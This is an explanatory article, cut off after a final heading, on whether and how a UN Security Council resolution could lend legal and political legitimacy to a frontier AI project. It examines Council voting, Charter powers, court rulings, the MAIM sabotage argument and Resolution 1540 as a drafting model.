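# UN Security Council approval as a source of legitimacy for a frontier AI project

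## The Security Council and the problem of an AI project that rivals fear

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its fifteen members can make decisions that all 193 UN member states are legally bound to carry out. A frontier AI project is an effort by a state, a company or a group of states to build the most capable AI systems yet. Such a project may alarm states outside it, because a country far ahead in AI might soon be far ahead in weapons too. Some strategists expect alarmed states to attack the project. Its sponsors might try to prevent this by asking the Council for a resolution supporting it. The Council would need the legal power to grant the request, and the United States and China would both have to let the resolution pass. Even if it passed, rivals might not change their behaviour.

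### How the Council decides

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, gives permanent seats on the Council to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. *Security Council*, a January 2026 UN News article by Mishra, lists the ten for that year as Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Five of them leave at the end of 2026. A government planning a resolution two years ahead therefore cannot know which states will hold ten of the fifteen votes.

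Each member has one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions also need nine, but Article 27 requires these to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member blocks a draft only by voting against it, although the article read literally would require all five to vote yes. A permanent member's vote against a draft that has the nine votes it needs is called a veto. According to the UN guide *Vote and Majority Required*, a permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to veto it may abstain, and the resolution then passes if nine other members support it.

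The voting rules give the elected members more weight than their reputation suggests. If all five permanent members vote in favour, a draft still needs the votes of four of the ten elected members. If China and Russia abstain, it needs six. Seven elected members can therefore defeat a text that all five permanent members want by withholding their votes. For decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a party to the dispute must abstain. This requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose binding measures once it has found a threat to the peace.

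The great-power veto was part of the Security Council's design almost from the start. In a rough research note on the making of the Charter, van der Merwe and Hadshar found it in an American draft from December 1943, eighteen months before the Charter was signed.

A resolution can pass without obliging anyone to do anything. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states agree that the Council acts on their behalf, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Together, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), these articles let the Council bind every member of the organisation. But much of what the Council adopts is recommendation. The verb usually indicates whether a paragraph is binding, since "decides" normally creates a duty and "urges" does not.

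Resolutions often contain both binding and non-binding paragraphs. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) gives the example of Resolution 1803, adopted that year, which tightened mandatory sanctions on Iran and also called on states, without obliging them, to "exercise vigilance" over public finance for trade with the country. When drafters want a text to be clearly binding, they tend to combine a finding that a threat to the peace exists, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides". At other times they leave its legal force vague because members would not otherwise agree. Members were still arguing years later over whether Resolution 242 of 1967, on the Arab-Israeli conflict, was binding. A contested resolution on AI could easily be just as ambiguous, leaving each side free to interpret it as it liked.

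The Council also speaks through its president, a post that rotates monthly among its members. The president issues statements on behalf of the whole Council without a vote, so all fifteen members have to go along with them. The Council does not use these statements, or its less formal press statements, to impose obligations. General Assembly resolutions face no veto, but outside the UN's budget and internal affairs they are only recommendations. A sponsor might win a large show of support in the Assembly, but it would have to go to the Council to impose obligations on other states.

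### Why rivals might sabotage the leading project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the best-known argument that other states would endanger a frontier AI project. It argues that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

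Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to come, if it comes, through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. If one system did world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner made 10,000 copies, a decade of development would fit into a year even if all this labour sped up progress only tenfold. The first state to build superintelligence might find a way to track every nuclear submarine or stop a retaliatory missile strike, and its rivals' nuclear deterrents would then be worth little. They call this position a strategic monopoly.

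Rivals are in danger whether or not the leading state keeps control of the AI it has built, because it can use a controlled system to dominate them, and an accident after loss of control would harm them along with everyone else. A sponsor therefore needs to offer both a promise of peaceful use and good safety engineering, since the promise does not prevent loss of control and the engineering does not prevent domination.

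Rivals also have the means to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage escalating from espionage to insiders tampering with training data, hackers covertly spoiling a training run, open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally missiles. Defence is much harder. They estimate that burying a datacentre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop spies on the staff. They conclude that a state should expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a forecast of how states will behave, not as a call to attack anyone.

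The word "believes" in that conclusion matters because a Council resolution might change what other governments believe about who controls a datacentre and what it is for, even though it cannot change what the datacentre can do. The word "any" matters because the Council can adopt a resolution with nine votes out of fifteen, while under MAIM a single capable state that remains unconvinced is enough to wreck the project. That state may have abstained or may not sit on the Council.

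The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are mixed evidence on how likely such sabotage is. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics who doubted the forecast. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Wildeford and Delaney, with David Abecassis, had also questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology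 and prepare to disrupt it. This is plausible, but a government that has prepared an attack may still not order it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anybody, because a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja partly grant this, but say the threat would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and make it spend heavily on protection.

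If the critics are right that governments move slowly, a sponsor needs the Council less and has some reason to avoid it. Asking for a resolution would announce the project to every foreign ministry, including those that had not been paying attention.

### What would make a project tolerable

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would invite an attack. They picture a desert compound full of AI chips that satellites can easily spot and missiles can reach. A large share of the leading researchers would be Chinese nationals, so excluding them to keep the work secret would mean giving up much of the talent. They argue that China would act before it knew whether the Americans had succeeded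 or lost control. In their diagram of possible outcomes, the typical result is extreme escalation, even on some branches where the American project gets ahead and stays under control.

They say far less about an international consortium. They give one sentence to the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. They class it as a variant of the monopoly strategy, compare it to the Baruch Plan (the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority) and observe that policymakers have shown less interest in it. This leaves open whether China would sabotage a project in which it held a share, which is the more interesting case for anyone thinking about the Council.

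They also do not name any body whose approval would spare a project. They do not mention the Security Council, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons only as historical comparisons. Instead, they propose ways to provide information and leverage: inspections to distinguish ordinary AI services from destabilising projects, verification that rivals can trust, and "joint off-switches" that let more than one state stop the work. In their conclusion, they allow that during a period of détente a slow recursion could go ahead under multilateral supervision, though they do not say who would supervise it, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits.

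Hendrycks and Khoja also don't say who might approve a project, but they are blunter about assurances. They say Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and even America's allies would have grounds for alarm at a recursion that might escape control. They favour multilateral talks on red lines, backed by verification. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change, after which a state that sabotaged such a project could easily justify doing so. A Council resolution in favour of a project would push opinion the other way, by putting the burden of justification on the saboteur.

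### Permission, protection and acceptance

"Legitimate" can mean that an AI project is lawful, that others are forbidden to interfere with it, or that other governments and publics treat it as rightful. A Security Council resolution can provide one of these without the others.

*Legal permission* makes an act lawful when it would otherwise be unlawful or legally doubtful. After North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, the Council determined in Resolution 82 that there had been a breach of the peace, then authorized a military response in Resolution 83. States that sent troops could cite the resolution as legal grounds, but no state was required to send them.

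*Legal protection* puts a duty on everyone else. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. It already gives a datacentre in Nevada legal protection against a foreign missile, whether or not the Council approves of the work inside. It is much less clear whether the article covers code that quietly ruins a training run, which is the kind of method Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try first.

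*Political acceptance* consists in how governments and publics behave, and it need not follow the law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council recognised the right of self-defence, which the United States already had under the Charter. This recognition added little in law, but it gave political cover to the American intervention in Afghanistan.

Suppose that the United States leads an AI project with several American companies and a few allied governments, using datacentres in the United States. The project is about to begin its largest training run, and its leaders hope that the resulting system will take over most of their AI research. China and Russia know roughly where and when the run will take place. Before it starts, the United States circulates a draft Security Council resolution that would declare the project lawful, require all states not to interfere with it, and welcome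 it as a benefit to humanity.

Washington needs the declaration of lawfulness least, since no treaty forbids a state to train a large AI model on its own territory. The ban on interference would be much more useful, but it has to be a binding decision, and China and Russia could each veto it. The words of welcome could go into a weaker text that more members might tolerate. They might not change any rival's mind, though, because the project looks very much like the Manhattan Project that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against. It would be led by the United States, located on American soil, and aimed at a recursion. Washington could add foreign inspectors to the draft, or a shared means of shutting the run down. Without some such measure, it would be asking Beijing to give up sabotage in exchange for assurances that Beijing could not check.

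## What the Charter and the courts allow the Council to approve

No article of the Charter mentions approving a technology project. The Council could still adopt the hypothetical American draft if it tied each part to a power it has. The draft's ban on interference needs a much stronger power than its statement welcoming the project.

### The powers in the Charter

Article 24 of the United Nations Charter requires the Council to follow the purposes and principles in the Charter's opening chapter, and refers to later chapters for its specific powers. In an advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's principal court, considered whether the Council has any powers beyond these. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, South Africa refused to leave, and in 1970 the Council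 declared its continued presence illegal in Resolution 276. The Court held that Article 24 itself gave the Council the authority to do this. It cited a 1947 statement by the UN Secretary-General that only the Charter's fundamental purposes and principles limit the Council's general powers.

On this reading, the Council need only see some connection with peace and security to welcome an AI project. A sponsor could make that connection by arguing that an agreed project is less dangerous than a race.

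The Council needs more legal authority to oblige other states to act than to approve a project. The Court concluded that members' duty under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions extends beyond enforcement measures under Chapter VII, although some had argued otherwise. It reasoned that Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general and comes directly after Article 24, not in Chapter VII. Article 25 would also be superfluous if it covered only enforcement, because Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures. The United Kingdom rejected this conclusion in the Council later that year, and lawyers still argue about it. A sponsor that wants to leave its rivals no room to dispute that they are bound will therefore use Chapter VII.

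Under Article 39 of Chapter VII, the Council must determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before it can recommend or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting off trade, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that those measures would be inadequate. Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, so it could address a resolution to the handful of states able to sabotage a well-defended datacentre.

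A ban on sabotage would fall under Article 41, since the ban itself involves no armed force. Lawyers have already read these articles broadly to cover new technology. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes that some read Article 41's phrase "other means of communication" as covering digital networks. Article 42 less clearly allows the Council to authorize cyber operations, because it names only air, sea and land forces, although some lawyers argue that its purpose supports a broader reading.

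Article 2(7) of the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a company training a model in Nevada looks like such a matter. An objection on this ground would be strongest if the Council tried to stop or inspect the project against American wishes. It would hardly apply to a resolution that the United States had asked for, but China could raise it against a resolution that required Beijing to police its own hackers. Article 2(7) exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a binding Article 41 decision would overcome the objection in either case.

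A duty created by the Council also outranks other treaties. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement, and Article 25 makes carrying out Council decisions a Charter obligation. It is less certain that a permission from the Council has the same priority. British forces in Iraq held Hilal Al-Jedda without trial for three years from 2004, under a resolution that authorized internment for security reasons. The House of Lords ruled in 2007 that this authorization displaced his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it did not, because the Council had not clearly obliged Britain to intern anyone.

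A resolution paragraph that only authorized an AI project might therefore not release its sponsors from a treaty restricting their work, but one ordering states to leave the project alone would override a treaty requiring them to act against it. Few treaties today would conflict with a resolution in either way, so Article 103 would matter mainly if states later agreed on binding red lines for AI.

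Article 40 gives the Council a more modest power. Before deciding on measures, the Council may call on the parties to accept provisional ones that do not affect their rights or claims. It could, without ruling on who was right, ask Washington to postpone the training run and Beijing to refrain from sabotage while the two negotiated. The Council would not be approving anything, but each government could accept the pause without conceding its case.

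### Whether AI could count as a threat to the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. As Security Council Report observes, the Council's findings under Article 39 are more political than legal, and it has found threats in situations far removed from war between states. The kind of technology does not matter in principle, because the Charter's main rules on peace and security concern effects rather than particular weapons.

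The Council made such a finding about Ebola on 18 September 2014, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177 as the virus spread through Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. According to the text reproduced in the United Nations press release *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177* (2014), the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. It reasoned that an uncontained outbreak could reverse recent progress in peacebuilding and lead to civil unrest. According to The Global Observatory, a publication of the International Peace Institute, this was the first time the Council had called a health issue a threat to peace, and a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The American representative put the number at 130.

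The resolution made the finding that allows the Council to act under Chapter VII, but the Council neither cited the chapter nor used its powers. It encouraged the affected governments to set up systems for diagnosis and isolation, called on other states to lift travel restrictions, and urged them to send medical teams. It "decided" only to keep the matter on its agenda. Within six weeks Australia, which had voted for the resolution, stopped processing visa applications from the affected countries. When the Council addressed COVID-19 in 2020, in Resolution 2532, it used the weaker language of Chapter VI, describing the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace.

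Resolution 2177, on Ebola, shows that the Council can treat something other than violence as a threat, and that it can do so because of what might happen next. The second point strengthens the case that the Council could act on AI before a disaster. But no country was behind the Ebola outbreak. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council, "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," and the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had asked the UN for help. A frontier AI project is the deliberate work of a particular country, which may have a veto, so the Council's unanimous vote on Ebola is poor evidence that it would agree about such a project.

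Legal scholars have given little attention to how Article 39 applies to AI. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of how institutions handle worldwide dangers, found only a handful of studies on whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. It mainly covers the use of AI in conflict, for instance to choose targets or spread disinformation. There is less practice to go on for the separate question of whether merely building a very powerful system could threaten the peace.

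Council members disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. Four members issued a joint statement in December 2025 linking AI to the Council's mandate, but even they took no position on governance, as the Stimson Center, an American research institute, pointed out.

If the Council were willing to make a finding, its members would have to agree on what threatened the peace. Naming the development of superintelligence would make the American project the obvious target for measures, while naming sabotage of AI facilities would put China in the wrong before it had done anything. The most promising choice is the rivalry between the two countries. The Council often describes the situation in a country as a threat without naming a culprit, and in Resolution 1540 it found that the spread of weapons of mass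 destruction in general was a threat. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that sabotage could escalate to missile strikes, a race between nuclear powers fits the ordinary meaning of a threat to the peace much better than a virus does.

A neutral finding would still have a drawback for the United States. Once the Council had declared the race a threat, any member could propose ending it by stopping the American project.

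### What courts have said about the limits

The Council's discretion is wide, and three sets of cases show how far courts will go in checking it.

In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Duško Tadić, the first person it tried, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The Appeals Chamber rejected his argument in October 1995. According to the ICTY's summary, the judges found that they could assess whether the Council had acted lawfully as far as they needed to settle their own authority. They accepted that a threat to the peace is largely a political concept, but held that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles when it finds one. Human Rights Watch records that they also held that the Council could create the tribunal under Article 41, although the article does not mention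 courts. If Article 41 can support a criminal tribunal, it can probably support an inspectorate for AI datacentres.

The Lockerbie orders concerned a conflict between a resolution and a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom accused two Libyans of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft, entitled it to try the men itself, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice for protection against coercion. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII, which required Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The Court then refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five, holding that the duty to carry out Council decisions appeared to cover the resolution and that Article 103 gave this duty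 priority over the Montreal Convention.

This was a preliminary ruling, and the Court expressly left open the resolution's final legal effect. In 1998 it allowed the case to proceed, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before a judgment. Even so, the orders give strong support to a sponsor of an AI resolution, because they suggest that the Council can override a rival's treaty rights even while the rival is defending them in court.

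*Kadi* points the other way. In 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The judges insisted that they were reviewing the EU regulation, not the resolution. The resolution still bound EU members under international law, but they needed a fairer procedure before they could lawfully apply it to him within the EU. An AI resolution would face the same problem if the Council listed suspected saboteurs or chip smugglers by name and ordered states to freeze their property. A plain duty on governments not to attack a datacentre would be much less open to this kind of challenge.

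No court has a general power to strike down a resolution. The International Court of Justice said in the Namibia opinion that it had no power of judicial review over UN bodies, although it went on to examine South Africa's objections. It also cannot hear a dispute between states that have not accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion on an AI resolution under Article 96, and no state could veto the request. Opponents might then invoke the sovereign equality of states, the first principle in Article 2. Their case would be weak against a resolution that only protected the American project from attack, but stronger against one that gave the United States the sole right to build superintelligence. An advisory opinion would not be binding, so getting the votes in the Council is a more serious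 obstacle than court review.

### Permission for something that no rule forbids

In international law, states are generally free to do what no rule forbids. The classic source is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, applied similar reasoning to weapons in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The court found no rules limiting a state's level of armaments except those the state itself had accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

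If states may build weapons unless they have agreed not to, they may surely train AI models, so the United States hardly needs the Council's permission to do so.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers reasons to doubt that states are that free. It examines whether they have a duty to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, which calls for action against grave dangers before the science is settled, and under the human right to life. But the precautionary principle developed mostly in environmental law, and states dispute how far it binds them even there. A duty to regulate is also much less than a ban, and a well-supervised project might easily fulfil it.

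Such a duty could nevertheless help a saboteur. International law allows a state injured by another state's wrongful act to respond with normally unlawful acts, called countermeasures, if they are proportionate and do not involve force. If the American project breached a duty of precaution, China could try to justify secretly corrupting a training run as a countermeasure, an excuse it would not have if the project were lawful.

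A Council declaration of lawfulness would therefore be useful mainly for denying states the excuse that the project is unlawful. The Namibia opinion gives some support for this use, because the International Court of Justice held that once the Council had declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal on behalf of all members, they were not free to disregard the illegality. By analogy, members might not be free to treat a project as unlawful once the Council had declared it lawful. But a court would have to go further than the Namibia opinion to reach that conclusion, since the opinion concerned a declaration against a state, not in favour of one. A declaration would be easier to defend if it depended on conditions, such as continued access for inspectors, because the conditions would give a reason to think the project met its duty of care.

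### What the law already forbids a saboteur

The case for banning interference depends on how much of it existing law does not cover. The methods that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use fall under different rules.

| Method | Position without a resolution | What a binding ban would add |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on the project | No general rule of international law forbids it | A new prohibition, but only if the text named espionage |
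| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Possibly unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty; states disagree | A clear prohibition |
| Wrecking cooling or power equipment by a cyberattack | Probably a use of force if the damage is serious | Less argument over how serious the damage must be |
| Firing missiles at the datacentre | A plain violation of Article 2(4) | Very little |

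The International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed", a passage that Security Council Report quotes in its discussion of new technology. Code that destroys a turbine can therefore count as force, but code that only makes a trained model worse, without damaging any equipment, is harder to classify. In the Nicaragua case, the Court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely. Whether to train a model is such a matter, but it is not obvious that a state has been coerced when its training run fails for no apparent reason.

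Governments have agreed in a series of UN expert reports that international law, including the Charter, applies in cyberspace, but they have not agreed on how it applies in cases like this. A specific duty not to interfere would therefore be most useful against covert tampering, where a violation is also hardest to prove. Security Council Report describes how attackers hide behind proxy servers and false flags, and how investigators who trace an operation to a particular device may still not know who ordered it. The United States could therefore have a strong legal claim but be unable to identify who was responsible.

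A rival that used open force would probably claim self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, even if the finished system could be used for one.

The Council considered a similar claim in June 1981, after Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad, and said it had acted to prevent a future nuclear attack. In Resolution 487 the Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat such acts. It also recognised the right of Iraq, which had accepted international inspection, to develop technology for peaceful purposes. The case closely parallels an attack on a datacentre and supports the sponsor's legal position. It gives the sponsor less assurance about how states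 will behave, because Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 and the Council adopted no resolution in response.

In a resolution on AI, the Council could go further than it did in Resolution 487 and answer the claim of self-defence in advance. It could state that conducting the project under agreed inspection is not an armed attack or the threat of one. It could also invoke Article 51, under which the right of self-defence lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary" to maintain peace. If inspection and a shared means of shutting the project down counted as those measures, a rival would have to explain why it still needed to strike. The rival could reply that the measures were not enough, and lawyers disagree about who decides whether they are. The Council could not remove the right altogether. If the United States used the finished system to attack China, China could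 defend itself regardless of what it had accepted before.

### Four sentences in the American draft

Suppose that Washington's draft contains these operative paragraphs:

- *Welcomes* the project as a contribution to the safe development of advanced AI;
- *Endorses* the project's plan for inspection and for sharing its benefits;
- *Authorizes* the participating states to carry out the training run;
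- *Decides* that all States shall refrain from any act intended to disrupt, damage or disable the project.

Paragraph 114 of the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion contains the standard test for which of these would bind anyone. The court said that a reader must look at the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes, and any other circumstances that help determine its legal consequences.

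"Welcomes" fails the test whatever the circumstances, because it expresses an attitude without requesting or requiring anything. A state that voted for the paragraph and later denounced the project would be embarrassed, but it would not breach any legal duty.

"Endorses" would have more practical content because it would put the Council's support behind a specific plan, but it would still not make the plan law. If Washington later expelled the inspectors, China could accuse it of abandoning terms the Council had supported, but could not point to a breach of Article 25. To make the plan binding, the drafters would need a separate paragraph in which the Council decided that the participating states must carry it out. They could follow Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and set out binding duties in other paragraphs.

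A resolution that "authorizes" the training run would permit it without obliging anyone to conduct or assist it. This would add little beyond a reply to the countermeasures argument. If Washington asked for authorization, it would also strengthen the view that large training runs require it, and other states could then object to its next run for lacking it. Authorization would be more useful for acts of doubtful legality, such as stopping ships on the high seas to search for smuggled AI chips.

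A paragraph that began "Decides that all States shall refrain" would create a legal duty. If the resolution also contained an Article 39 determination and referred to Chapter VII, a state would struggle to argue that the paragraph was only advice. The duty would bind UN members that had voted against the resolution and those without a seat on the Council, as the Court said of decisions in general in paragraph 116.

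States could still dispute which acts the paragraph covers. A Chinese ban on exporting rare-earth metals to American chip suppliers, for example, might count as "intended to disrupt". China would also want to know when the duty ended. If the text set no end date or conditions, China would have to leave the project alone even after it had become a weapons programme, and the United States could veto any later resolution releasing China from the duty. An expiry date, or a clause suspending the duty when inspectors lost access, would give the United States less protection but make the paragraph much easier for other states to accept.

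If China refused to accept "decides", the sponsors might fall back on "calls upon all States to refrain". That wording can still be binding. In paragraph 5 of Resolution 276, the Council only "calls upon" states to avoid dealings with South Africa that conflicted with the Council's declaration that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, yet the Court held that the paragraph was binding. The Court derived detailed duties from the paragraph and the declaration. For example, states must not make treaties in which South Africa acted on Namibia's behalf, or enter economic dealings that strengthened South Africa's hold on the territory.

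The Court relied on much more than the verb. The Council had referred to members' obligations under Article 25 in an earlier resolution on Namibia, and it had already declared South Africa's presence illegal. The American draft would have no such history. If China's ambassador also said during the negotiations that China accepted "calls upon" because it created no obligation, that statement would be part of the discussions to be considered under paragraph 114, and the United States would find it very hard to claim later that the "calls upon" paragraph was binding.

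## Resolution 1540 as a model for AI

The last paragraph of the American draft would put a duty on every state, with no war or crisis in a particular country to justify it. The Council did something similar on 28 April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and anyone else acting without a government's authority. Lawyers call it a legislative resolution because its duties are general and open-ended, like those in a treaty. It is an obvious starting point for a Council resolution on AI, but the Council used it to forbid and regulate, and did not endorse any programme in it.

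### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) opens by finding that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the means of delivering them, threatens international peace and security, as Chapter VII requires. Ahlström points out in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that this finding covers all proliferation, including proliferation to governments; most of the duties that follow are narrower.

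Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use the weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against the same conduct, and against attempting, assisting or financing it. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for weapons and related materials, secure and physically protect them, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports and re-exports, with penalties for violations. These duties also cover a government's own stocks, because paragraph 3 is not limited to non-State actors.

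A footnote defines a non-State actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it includes a trader who sells centrifuge parts for money as well as a terrorist group. It excludes a private contractor that assembles warheads for the American government, because the contractor acts under that government's authority.

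In paragraph 4 the Council set up a committee of all fifteen members, for no more than two years, and called on states to report to it within six months. The Council set no penalty for states that ignored their duties. In paragraph 5 it decided that nothing in the resolution would conflict with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Without that clause, a government might have argued that Article 103 of the Charter let the resolution override those treaties. The clause also preserved the privileged position of the five permanent members, since the NPT recognises only them as nuclear-weapon states.

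### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. The existing treaties mainly dealt with the spread of weapons from one state to another, and amending them would have taken years. The first draft went round the five permanent members in October 2003 (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*). The talks formally stayed among the five until March 2004, although other governments and campaign groups got hold of the texts. The subject became more pressing in February 2004, when the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology (Stimson Center, *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*).

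The United States wanted more than domestic laws. In 2003 it had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose eleven original members agreed to stop suspicious shipments by sea, air and land. International law gave them little right to seize cargo on the high seas. In 2002 a Spanish warship had boarded the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the Americans had to let the ship go. According to Ahlström, Washington hoped the Council would supply the authority to seize such cargo. The drafts of December 2003 called on states to cooperate to prevent such shipments and "if necessary interdict" them. China was the last permanent member to agree to the text, and only after the word "interdict" was removed. Paragraph 10 of the final version calls for "cooperative action" consistent with international law, so it gave the Initiative's members no new powers.

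This failed request may be the most instructive part of the history for a frontier AI project. The United States ran the Initiative with partners it chose, and it would run the project in the American draft the same way. China accepted demanding duties for every state, including itself, but would not let the Council expand the rights of an American-led group.

The Council did give some groups of states a weaker endorsement in the preamble, where it welcomed "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation". Ahlström takes this to mean the informal clubs of supplier countries that coordinate export controls, and finds it notable because many countries outside the clubs regarded them as barriers to trade. The Council did not name the clubs. A sponsor might similarly get it to welcome "cooperative arrangements for the safe development of advanced AI" and then claim that its own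 project was one of them, but Beijing could claim the same for a Chinese project.

### The open debate and the vote

The Council held an open debate on 22 April 2004 at the request of members outside the talks. It drew about 50 speakers, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004). Most supported the aim, but most also had reservations about the Council making general law for everyone else. The American ambassador, James Cunningham, argued that a resolution was the quickest way to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, as summarised in *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) by USINFO, the American government's information service.

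Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, replied that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties dealt with it. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he also argued that the Council was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation because five nuclear-armed states held vetoes in it. India, which like Pakistan had nuclear weapons but had not joined the NPT, complained that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance.

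The sponsors made concessions before and after the debate. They added a paragraph encouraging states to carry out disarmament treaties in full, and removed the phrase "illicit acquisition" from the preamble because it suggested that some states could acquire such weapons licitly. The United States resisted any follow-up committee until about two weeks before the vote. The committee's planned term then grew from six months to two years.

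The Council adopted the text unanimously, with Pakistan, then an elected member, voting in favour, as the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) records. In a statement reproduced in the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Pakistan explained that the sponsors had revised the draft three times to meet its concerns and those of others. It still maintained that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world", and relied on the sponsors' assurance that each state would decide the content of its own laws. A government could likewise vote for an AI resolution while denying that the Council can legislate, so the sponsor could infer little from that vote about whether the government would accept the next resolution.

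### Whether the Council may make general law

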